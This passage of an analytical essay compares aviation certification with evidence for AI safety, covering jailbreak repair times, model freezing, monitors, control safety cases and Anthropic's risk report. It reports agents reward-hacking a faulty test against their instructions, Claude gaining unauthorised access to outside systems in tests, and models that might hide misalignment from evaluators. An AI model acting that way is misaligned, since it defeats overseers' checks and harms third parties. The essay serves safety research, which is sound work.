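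As in aviation security, nobody can turn a measure of difficulty into a yearly probability of disaster without knowing how many people will try.

### Time to repair

For an attack that many people share, the harm depends on how long it keeps working:

harmful uses ≈ uses per day × days until the repair

If people use a jailbreak 1,000 times a day, a developer who repairs it in 2 days instead of 20 prevents 18,000 harmful uses. Developers can measure their repair times and improve them with practice. Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, which could expose an attacker who is still searching for a jailbreak.

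Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A company's repair time may therefore look short because it is counted from when the company learns of the jailbreak. The relevant period starts at the first harmful use, which the company may never discover.

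A short repair time is evidence that the total number of harmful uses will be limited, but not that the first one won't happen. Fast repair is reasonable protection against fraud or spam, where each use does a little harm, but poor protection if a single success could help somebody make a weapon.

### A limit for a named class of attacker

Cryptographers can make a stronger kind of claim. As Nasr and colleagues explain, they typically define security against every possible attacker within stated limits on computing power. Someone who guesses a 128-bit key by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, at a trillion guesses a second, would need about 10¹⁹ years. The attacker may choose the guesses in any order, and the figure still holds. (It does depend on there being no shortcut, which cryptographers usually have to assume.)

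Nobody has a comparable argument for the safeguards on a language model, because nobody knows how to describe all the inputs that defeat them. Developers can still name the attackers their evidence covers. For the production version of Constitutional Classifiers, they could say that bounty participants without access to the model's internals spent about 1,736 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak. This is more useful than saying "the safeguards are robust", because readers can compare those participants with the attackers they worry about.

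But it covers only the people who tried, whereas the cryptographer's claim covers everyone within the limits. A similar statement about the third version in the table held for the bounty participants but not for the outside experts. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence is not secure in the cryptographic sense if an attacker can overcome it by running a cluster of ordinary AI chips for a day.

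## Can the missing conditions be restored by restricting an AI system?

Makers of aircraft equipment also want to use AI, but mostly small neural networks. These are the same kind of mathematical function as a general-purpose model, but may have about 20,000 adjustable numbers instead of billions. Regulators want to restrict such a network so that ordinary aviation evidence applies to it again. They intend to approve a network whose numbers no longer change, for a stated function and within stated operating limits, often with a simpler system ready to take over when it errs.

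### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. A learned system finishes its training before approval and then stays fixed, while a learning system keeps changing in service. The maker of a learned system may collect data in flight and use it to train a better version, but the FAA wants safety evidence for every new version. A learning system has no fixed version to approve, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process. The FAA treats that as a low-priority research topic.

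Freezing a network restores part of what stable physics provides for a wing, because the network that flies is the one that engineers tested. But it doesn't make the network's behaviour easier to explain. Engineers normally trace each piece of software back to a requirement for the aircraft, but they can't do this for the individual numbers inside a network. They also usually check how much of the code their tests exercise, but this doesn't help with a network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every part of a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

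### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is approved to work. For a network that recognises runways, it might specify the weather, the light, the distance and the types of runway. As with the icing charts in Appendix C, the maker uses it to decide which conditions to test, and the pilot uses it to decide which conditions to avoid.

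According to Stefani (2026), EASA expects the applicant to show that the domain is complete, meaning that tests have covered all the relevant conditions inside it. Stefani sees an engineering gap between this demand and what developers can do. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026) criticizes EASA for giving developers no further guidance on how to define a domain, and proposes tables for doing so.

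The icing charts left out the large drops that caused the Roselawn crash, and a runway network's domain could have a similar gap. It could cover every combination of fog, rain and darkness and still omit something nobody thought to list, such as fresh tyre marks over the runway numbers. A person or an instrument also has to notice when the aircraft leaves the domain.

### Where the guidance stands

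As of early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has finished its rules for AI on aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe EASA as writing standards first and the FAA as learning from individual projects.

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human involvement. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2 (EASA, 2026). Proposed Issue 03, from June 2026, was open for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts (EASA, 2026).

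EASA took its first step towards rules in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI trustworthiness. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and was open for comment for three months, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation (Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025)). EASA's September paper mentions only the first proposal.

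Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly writing a standard for developing learned systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The drafting group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will be limited to systems whose failure would have at most a "major" effect. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the drafters could not agree on guidance for the hazardous and catastrophic classes, which EASA will also exclude at first. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network rather than on how the finished network performs. It wants measurements of the network's expected error and of how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, among other things.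 Littlewood and Strigini made a similar objection about software much earlier, arguing that a good development process is only weak evidence that the resulting product is good.

The FAA planned to draft general policy on AI by the end of 2024 and to publish papers on particular uses in early 2026. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (March 2026) said the agency was still drafting policy on autopilots that adapt in flight. In late September, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any topic.

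But the FAA has agreed with Collins on the evidence needed for one small network, which recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose this function for a first attempt because the pilot makes the decision and a bad recommendation would have only a minor effect. Although the agreement is useful as a precedent for documenting evidence, it is a weak precedent for approving any system that could bring an aircraft down.

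### A collision table that fits on an aircraft

ACAS X is a more demanding case. It is a new generation of the equipment that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers calculate a score Q(s, a) in advance for each piece of advice a in each situation s. In flight, the system looks up the situation and gives the advice with the highest score.

The full table of scores takes hundreds of gigabytes. Even a much reduced version needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, whereas a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues trained such networks for two simplified public versions of the system in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

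| | Horizontal version | Vertical version |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to each network | Distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft | Difference in height, both aircraft's vertical speeds, time until they are closest |
| Possible pieces of advice | 5, such as "strong left" | 9, such as "do not climb" |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Situations the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
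| Memory, including corrections | About 5 megabytes | About 234 megabytes |

The intended domain is a class of controlled European airspace in which every aircraft broadcasts its position. The pilot has to check that the advice is safe before following it. The domain also has numerical limits. The vertical version, for instance, covers height differences up to 8,000 feet and vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second.

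Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the network on the same data. This is reasonable here because the data include every situation in the table and the network only has to reproduce them. It would normally be a serious mistake, because developers usually need to keep some data back to test how a network handles cases that were not in its training data.

An accuracy of 97.77% would be far too low for a collision warning, so the researchers added a "safety net". After training, they ran the networks on every situation in the table and stored the right advice wherever a network was wrong. The horizontal version needed roughly 7,500 corrections and the vertical one 810,000. The system checks this list first and consults the network only if the situation isn't there. It therefore agrees with the original table in every listed situation. This would be true even with a poor network, but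 the list of corrections would be longer.

EASA wants applicants to put a limit on how much worse a network could perform on new inputs than on its training data. For large networks, statistical theory gives limits too loose to be useful. The safety net avoids this problem because none of the listed situations is new.

The FAA is wary of backups in general. In its roadmap, it asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance isn't the main system. For the collision table, the reason is limited memory, since the corrections fit on the aircraft but the whole table doesn't. Other designs will need a different reason, which some may not have.

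### What the safety net leaves out

Real aircraft are almost never exactly in one of the listed situations, so the system uses the nearest one, whereas the original system blends the scores of neighbouring situations. The horizontal table has 41 bearings for a full circle. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and choosing the nearest one can put the other aircraft's direction off by up to 4.5 degrees. At the table's greatest distance of 56,000 feet, that is a sideways error of about 4,400 feet. An earlier safety net by other researchers covered all the situations between the listed ones, but only for fixed speeds and for the moment of closest approach.

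The guarantee also covers only whether the advice matches the table. If the table gives bad advice in some situation, the safety net will repeat it.

Christensen and colleagues warn that their versions are much smaller than the real system. The horizontal one assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. They estimate that the full range would require about 1.2 billion situations for each network. If the networks still got 0.35% of them wrong, each would need about 4.2 million corrections. At the current 210 bytes per correction, one network's list would take nearly 900 megabytes. More compact storage could cut this by more than 90%, but the horizontal version has 40 networks, each with its own list.

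The safety net does remove one opportunity for attackers. An attacker can often make a neural network give a wrong answer by slightly changing its input. This system moves every input to a listed situation and always gives the table's answer for that situation. In the earlier sum, the chance of failure p(x) is zero for every x, so an attacker gains nothing by changing how often each x occurs.

An attacker can still send a false position, and the system will then give the right advice for an aircraft that isn't there. That threat belongs with the rules on electronic attack and has little to do with the network. EUROCAE's separate report on information security for AI systems is still a draft.

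### Freezing a general-purpose model

Neither regulator has guidance suited to a general-purpose model controlling an aircraft. EASA planned to discuss large language models as an emerging technology at a September 2026 event. Developers can still adopt the restrictions, although each does less to restore the missing conditions for a large model than for a collision-avoidance table.

Fixing the weights is the easiest restriction to arrange. It ensures that the same input has the same range of possible outputs tomorrow as today, which is the closest an AI model can come to stable physics. But the developer has to freeze more than the weights, since a change of harness alone greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores. EASA already requires an analysis of what must be reassessed when a maker changes the hardware or software that runs an approved network. A similar rule for general-purpose models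 would cover the harness, the tools, the standing instructions and the limit on computing time.

An agent that keeps notes between tasks is a harder case because, although its weights are fixed, its behaviour in the tenth week depends on what it wrote in the first nine. For safety evidence, it is closer to a system that is still learning than to one that has finished. The developer could erase the notes after each task, but users would then have to tell the agent everything again.

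A frozen model can also still behave unexpectedly in untested situations, as Betley and colleagues' model with a hidden marker did.

Freezing a model has another drawback that matters much less for aircraft wings. A jailbreak that works today will keep working until the developer changes something, and having to assemble evidence for a new version delays the repair.

One compromise is to freeze the model and keep updating a separate filter that can only block its answers. A new filter may wrongly block useful answers, but it cannot make the model produce a harmful one, so approving it should require much less evidence than approving a new model. Similarly, airlines can maintain their security programmes without recertifying the aircraft.

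### Limiting users and tools

Limiting who may use a model reduces the number of potential attackers, as searching passengers does for aircraft. If one in 10,000 users wants to do serious harm, a service with 100 million users has 10,000 attackers. If the developer admits only 1,000 users, and they are no more hostile than average, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is an attacker.

Attackers will apply for access, so the developer also has to check who applicants are and what they do. Some attackers will still get through or steal an approved account. Restricting access partly restores the assumption that nobody is attacking, but it prevents everyone without approval from using the model. It doesn't prevent prompt injection, where the attacker is the author of a web page or an email rather than a user. To prevent that, the developer would also have to restrict what the model reads.

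Limits on an agent's tools reduce the harm a failure can do rather than its probability. Suppose a company lets an agent make payments of up to $50, no more than 20 times a day, and the bank enforces both limits. The company can then lose at most $1,000 a day through these payments, regardless of how the agent was trained, what its prompt says or who attacks it. The company can make that argument without any of the three preconditions.

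Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe arguments of this form, in which any behaviour within certain bounds is safe, and warn that their assumptions are difficult to validate. One such assumption, that Claude had no internet access during its cybersecurity exercises, was false because of the set-up error. Somebody has to check whether the system is connected, much as inspectors check that a test aircraft matches its drawings.

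Tool limits make an agent much less useful, because one that may not send, buy or change anything leaves most of the work to its user. They also do almost nothing to prevent harm from information itself, since a model with no tools can still explain how to make a weapon.

### A narrow task and a monitor

An airline might use a general-purpose model only to answer questions about baggage. It can then record the questions customers ask, count how often each kind occurs and test the model on a representative sample. This restores much of the second precondition, the measured hazard.

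A complete check like the one for the collision table is impossible. A question of only 100 tokens, each chosen from 50,000, can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. The limits of the domain are also vague. A computer can easily check whether another aircraft is within 56,000 feet, but deciding whether a message is really about baggage takes judgement, and attackers can try to fool whatever makes the decision.

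The strength of the safety guarantee depends heavily on how the airline narrows the task. If it instructs the model to discuss only baggage, the model keeps all its other abilities, and a jailbreak may bring them out. Further training on baggage questions may not remove them either, and narrow training can have broad side effects, as the experiments with insecure code showed. The guarantee is much stronger if the model can only choose one of 200 answers written by staff. The worst possible result is then an approved answer to the wrong question. But the airline then loses most of the benefit of a general-purpose model, and a much smaller one might do as well.

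A monitor allows the model to be less restricted, provided that checking an answer is easier than producing it. A proof-checking program can verify a mathematical proof line by line, however the model found it. For most requests, such as medical advice or a business plan, no simple program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Developers instead use other AI models as monitors, but these also make errors. They may share the main model's weaknesses, in which case both failures would count as one under the FAA's rule on independence.

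People are not dependable monitors either. Kroll and Berzins note that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective because they come to rely on the system, tire of alarms and lose their skills through lack of practice. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The regulators see a place for general-purpose models in work that others will check. The FAA suggests studying language models for testing software and reviewing safety documents, but warns that they can invent material. EASA would not necessarily require a maker to qualify a tool if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This checking may take up much of the time that the model saved.

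### Withdrawing access

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, much as regulators grounded A320-family aircraft until airlines had fixed them. Switching the model off restores none of the missing conditions, but it limits how long people rely on a wrong conclusion after someone discovers the error, so it helps most with harm that builds up slowly.

The power to withdraw a model is useful only if the developer is willing to use it, and withdrawing a model becomes harder as more hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it. Aviation keeps a reduced network of radio beacons so that crews can still land if they lose GPS. Customers of an AI service would similarly need a tested way to work without it. Maintaining that backup costs money, and staff would have to practise using it.

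### Open weights

Most of these restrictions depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can choose the users, the tools and the task, remove the filters and continue the training, as OpenAI's own team did when it tested gpt-oss. A licence can forbid such changes, but it is hard to enforce against somebody working in private, whereas regulators can ground an airliner partly because they know who operates it. The developer also cannot recall the copies.

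Open weights can be an advantage for an operator who wants to follow the restrictions. A hospital that downloads a model can freeze it, disconnect it from the internet and be sure that the developer won't change it. The safety evidence for the hospital's system can be as good as for a closed model, or better, because outside experts can examine the weights. However, that evidence doesn't cover other copies of the model.

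Publishing a model does little harm if the model is narrow. Christensen and colleagues released their trained networks, correction lists and code for anyone to download and alter. Someone could make a copy give dangerous advice, and an aircraft maker would have to keep that copy out of its products. But a network that has about 21,000 adjustable numbers and turns three measurements into one of five turning instructions has no hidden knowledge of weapons or hacking for an attacker to extract.

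## Which rules of aviation evidence still hold for AI?

A small network with a complete list of corrections can meet aviation's rules almost as they stand, but a general-purpose model can't. However, the rules depend on different preconditions, and some rules don't depend on any of them.

| Rule | Precondition | For a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Tie each claim to a requirement | None | Holds |
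| Record the exact version tested | None | Holds, if "version" includes the harness and tools |
| Have someone independent check | None | Holds |
| State and justify assumptions | None | Holds |
| Assume a failure, however unlikely | None | Holds where something outside the model can limit the harm |
| Add a margin | A smooth response in known units | Needs changing |
| Treat safeguards as independent | No common cause | Needs changing |
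| Monitor after approval | Failures that people notice | Needs changing |
| Show a rate near one in a billion | All three | Fails |
| Extrapolate from selected test points | Stable physics | Fails |
| Give credit for similarity | Stable physics | Fails |
| Give credit for past service | No adaptive attacker | Fails |

### Requirements before tests

Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical software, describe in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) how engineers build a system such as an autopilot. The engineers write down its surroundings and what it is supposed to do, and look for ways the two together could cause harm. They derive safety requirements from these hazards and check that the requirements deal with every hazard. They specify how the system works only after this check, and then build and verify it.

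Bloomfield and Rushby state that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a verification failure, although engineers verify mostly by reviewing code and testing. They attribute the accidents to wrong or missing requirements. The A320 dive of 2025 might be an exception, depending on what the investigators conclude. If they are right, AI developers who put most of their effort into testing are working on the step that gives aviation the least trouble.

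The developer of a general-purpose model can't list the hazards, because it doesn't know where people will use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave that work to whoever builds an application. Similarly, the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software separately from the aircraft it runs on.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes and requires that fewer than one summary in 1,000 omits a recorded allergy. If staff test the model on 3,000 typical notes that mention an allergy and find no omissions, they can be 95% confident that it meets the requirement. A high score on a general medical benchmark would be much weaker evidence, because nobody chose its questions with allergies in mind.

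The developer can still help by making claims that an application builder can use, as a metal supplier does when it guarantees an alloy's strength. Few developers do this now. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR, which would carry out some of the investigations the essay calls for, but readers can easily check this criticism against the companies' own documents.

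### The version and the outside checker

An aircraft inspector compares the test aircraft with its drawings. The equivalent for AI is a record of the weights, harness, tools, standing instructions and token budget. The record should also cover how updates reach users. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

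Recording which version the evidence covers is easy, but the evidence also has to be available while that version is still in use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that it covers the models of 15 July. METR published it on 5 November, almost four months later. An airline can't fly a new aircraft type until the regulator has finished checking it, whereas AI companies often release a model before the outside review is published.

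Outside checking has already changed what is known about AI systems. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and then wrote an updated review anticipating changes to the report. Preparing for a check can also help. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

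The FAA can refuse a design, but METR has no such power. Anthropic even had the right to veto publication of METR's October review of the company's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if a company did veto one, the public might never learn that it existed.

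### Stating the assumptions

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an unexamined assumption can undermine a safety rule. Its flight-control software pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and counter it within seconds, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic, and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. Two aircraft crashed after false sensor readings, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

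Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification. Following that law, the FAA emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them. A maker that can't justify a critical assumption has to make its analysis more conservative or show that changing the assumption wouldn't materially change the conclusion.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart proposed a similar duty for AI developers in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They identify several assumptions behind AI tests, including these:

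- the developer has thought of all the important ways the model could cause harm;
- the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real danger;
- the testers have brought out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that many such assumptions can't currently be justified well. They want regulators who rely on tests to halt development if a test shows unacceptable danger or if the developer can't adequately justify the assumptions.

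This looks much harsher than the FAA's rule, mostly because the two industries have different ways of dealing with a doubtful assumption. An aircraft maker that is unsure of a valve's failure rate can assume a higher one, but an AI developer that is unsure whether it has thought of every danger has no number to adjust. When an aircraft maker is in the same position, for instance because it can't show that two failures are independent, the FAA also rejects the argument.

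The FAA's option of showing that a safety conclusion doesn't depend on a doubtful assumption deserves more attention from AI developers, because it gives them an alternative to stopping. For example, a cap on an agent's payments limits the loss whether or not the agent would try to steal. The developer has to keep restricting the system until the doubtful assumption no longer matters, or accept that it has no safety case.

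Writing down an assumption is useful mainly because outsiders can then challenge it. The assumption can still be false. Boeing knew what it was assuming about pilots, but the assumption was wrong.

### Designing for the failure

Aviation sometimes does without probabilities. The FAA exempts escape slides and emergency lights from its usual limits on failure rates, because evacuations vary so much that nobody can work out the probability of each kind. Instead, it requires specific design features or demonstrations. For a slide, US rules call for five deployments in a row without a failure. At 95% confidence, five successes rule out only failure rates above about 45%, so the test isn't meant to show that the failure rate is low.

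Certain brake failures are exempt for a related reason. They can happen in such varied circumstances that the FAA considers their frequency and outcome indeterminate. It instead limits their effect by requiring that a single failure not more than double the aircraft's stopping distance.

Engine makers work hard to keep the spinning discs inside an engine from breaking, but the rules still require the aircraft maker to take precautions in case one does, however unlikely that is. In 1989 the fan disc in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart, and its fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crew steered using the thrust of the remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, where 112 of the 296 people on board died. The manufacturer later added a valve to preserve some hydraulic fluid after such damage.

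A developer can reason in the same way without any of the three preconditions. The developer assumes that the model has been jailbroken or is trying to do harm, and asks what would happen next. If an agent with access to a company's files could delete them all, the company needs backups that the agent can't reach. The argument then depends on the backups, which are ordinary computer equipment that engineers have good evidence about.

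*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, using the example of an agent that works inside an AI company and might steal sensitive data. One team designs models to steal data and measures whether the company's safeguards stop them in a copy of the real working environment. The developer doesn't have to estimate how likely the real model is to attempt theft.

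However, the sketch brings back a precondition, because it depends on the attacking team having brought out the model's full ability to steal data, and testers can't be sure of that. This makes it weaker than a payment cap, which holds regardless of what the model can do within the limit. The developer should therefore prefer physical or financial limits where possible, and use staged attacks for risks those limits don't cover.

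Bloomfield and Rushby also want protection outside the model. They dismiss red-teaming as weak assurance, and compare adjusting a model to make it safe with putting a fox in charge of the henhouse. They prefer "guards", simple systems that monitor a few measurements and intervene when one leaves its safe range. For example, operators can protect a nuclear reactor by monitoring pressure, temperature and flow, without modelling everything in the core.

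Guards work best for AI agents, because an agent's actions pass through banks, file systems and networks that can block them. They work less well for written answers, which have no simple measurements for a guard to monitor.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often combine safeguards, such as by having a second model check the first one's answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerously wrong answer once in 100 requests, and the checker misses one wrong answer in 20. If their errors are independent, a wrong answer reaches the user once in 2,000 requests. If the checker shares half of the model's mistakes, one reaches the user once in 200 requests.

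Different AI models are likely to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so models choosing at random among the wrong ones would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Knight and Leveson found roughly the same thing with separately written programs, so buying the checker from a competitor only partly reduces the risk of shared mistakes.

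Errors of this kind are already in the models when the developer installs them. AI agents can also acquire the same fault as one another while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. An agent cheated if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade, instead of submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault.

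Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If two agents cheated independently at the 7% rate, both would do so about once in 200 cases. If the second has seen the first one's accepted cheat, it is more like once in 15. (The comparison is rough, because the two rates come from different experiments.)

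Vaid also tested an AI reviewer, which worked very well as a check on individual submissions, approving only one of 172 cheats. But 34% of the agents that saw those cheats in the shared file then cheated themselves, even though the file marked nearly all the cheats as rejected. A company could remove rejected work from the file so that other agents can't copy it, much as aircraft makers keep redundant systems physically apart.

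In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when a cheat had already been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after one warning.

The results vary widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. These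 results justify testing agents in groups, but they are not a good basis for predicting how often cheating spreads in ordinary business use.

Developers can keep the rule on independence in a modified form. A developer can collect cases where the main model failed and count how many the checker misses, rather than assume that the two fail independently. If the checker catches all of 300 such failures, its miss rate on failures of that kind is below 1%, with 95% confidence. This method can support rates of one in a hundred, but not one in a million. It also provides little evidence about attackers, who will look for inputs that get past both the model and the checker.

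### Margins and monitoring

Testers need a scale to set a safety margin. They can measure token budgets, so they can test well above the budget they expect an attacker to use. Because they have no such scale for other improvements, they can only set the danger threshold early and hope to notice when a model reaches it.

Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that could automate AI research. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for this ability had saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Saturated tests can't measure how much margin is left before the threshold, which is part of why it is hard to tell whether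 the models had crossed it.

Anthropic also updated the threshold itself between its February and August reports. It may have had good reasons, since people learn which abilities matter. But an aircraft maker can't revise the safety factor of 1.5 between two wing tests, because the regulator sets it.

Monitoring after approval works only if people notice failures. This condition is easy to overlook in aviation because everybody knows when an airliner crashes. Anthropic found its fourth case of unauthorised access seven months after it happened. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, which led the company to revise a past rating for chemical and biological weapons. An absence of reported incidents is weak evidence when incidents can go unreported for that long.

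A developer can measure how much its monitoring misses by planting staged incidents. Suppose staff hide 200 of them among real transcripts and the search finds 150, so it catches about three-quarters of such cases. If it also finds four real incidents, the developer can estimate that there were five or six in all. That estimate will be too low if real incidents are harder to spot than staged ones, which seems likely.

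### Rules that no longer work

Nobody can establish a failure rate near one in a billion for a general-purpose model, because every method aviation uses to establish such a rate depends on a condition that the model doesn't meet. That rate would also be the wrong target for AI, because aviation measures it per flight hour. A large fleet flies millions of hours a year, but an AI service may handle a billion requests in a day, so one disaster per billion requests would mean an average of one disaster a day.

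Interpolating between test points fails because small changes in a model's situation can have large effects. In Vaid's example, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone and read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked in teams with an empty shared file and did not get the sentence, 4 cheated. Vaid concludes that the sentence was enough to produce the cheating. A tester can't infer the behaviour between instructions with the sentence and instructions without it. Tests at selected points are still useful for finding faults.

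Arguments from similarity rely on stable physics, which AI lacks. A new bracket made of the same alloy as the old one follows the same physical laws when it cracks, so an engineer can work out which differences between the two matter. A new version of a model may differ from the old one in ways that nobody chose. For example, the same added line cut cheating sharply in Fable 5.2 but hardly at all in Fable 5.1.

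Past service is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for aviation because AI safety evidence can't leave out attackers. Downer credits aviation's safety largely to accumulated service experience, which comes from facing hazards such as birds and storms that don't learn from it. A model's first year without incidents may mean only that nobody had yet found the jailbreak that many people will use in the second.

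### One safety argument, rule by rule

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the fullest safety arguments that any AI company has published. It runs to 186 pages and covers the period from February to July. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings sets out eight claims, each graded in words. In simplified form, the most important ones are:

- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly;
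- severe misalignment that is unknown to Anthropic and affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely;
- if such misalignment does exist, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe;
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.

The argument does well on several of the rules that need no preconditions. Anthropic states which models it covers and lists four limitations, each a way in which an assumption might be false. For example, the models' relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. The FAA would approve of disclosing such a limitation, though it would be unlikely to certify an aircraft made of metal that might change in the same way.

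Anthropic's safety argument does less well at assuming a failure. The FAA's approach is to assume that a part fails and then show that the aircraft survives. Anthropic is most confident that hidden misalignment of this kind is absent, calling it "very unlikely". It rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to cope if the misalignment were present. Its argument therefore depends mostly on showing that the fault is absent, which aviation accepts only in narrow cases.

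Four lines of evidence support the claim that this misalignment is absent: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately used bad training, a review of how the models were actually trained, and tests of the finished models. The appeal to earlier models is credit for similarity. The other three are better evidence, but multiplying the four lines' chances of error together could understate the risk. Suppose each line had a 30% chance of missing a misaligned model. If the lines were independent, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if 10% of misaligned models were good enough at appearing aligned to defeat all four at once, the chance that all four miss would be about 10%, even if each line's overall chance of missing were still 30%.

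The review by Jurkovic and colleagues reaches the same overall conclusion as Anthropic, but for different reasons. Their best guess is that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They are also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

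This matters more for the next model than for the ones under review. The argument that models are safe because their abilities are limited gets weaker each time the models improve, while a good argument based on safeguards doesn't necessarily weaken. If the reviewers are right, Anthropic reached an acceptable conclusion, but its evidence won't support that conclusion for long.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company concedes many criticisms without changing its conclusions. That is a little unfair, since Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". But Mowshowitz also points to lapses that the report discloses, including a training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour, and agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. In aviation, the claim that a failure is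 extremely improbable applies only to aircraft built and maintained by approved procedures. Similarly, a safety argument based on Anthropic's intended procedures would hold only if the company followed them, and its disclosures show that it did not always do so.

The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may well catch errors, as Vaid's AI reviewer did, but it isn't independent by aviation's standard, because a fault in how Anthropic trains its models could affect both the reviewer and the models under assessment.

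### Is an aircraft the right comparison?

Some AI safety researchers think the comparison with aircraft is misleading. An airliner has a huge number of parts that engineers understand and can test, and the main question is how often they fail in realistic conditions. An AI system may consist of a few tools around one model that nobody understands as well. Nearly all the danger comes from the model, which might also act against the people running it. On this view, AI safety work is more like protecting an organisation against a disloyal employee than designing an aircraft.

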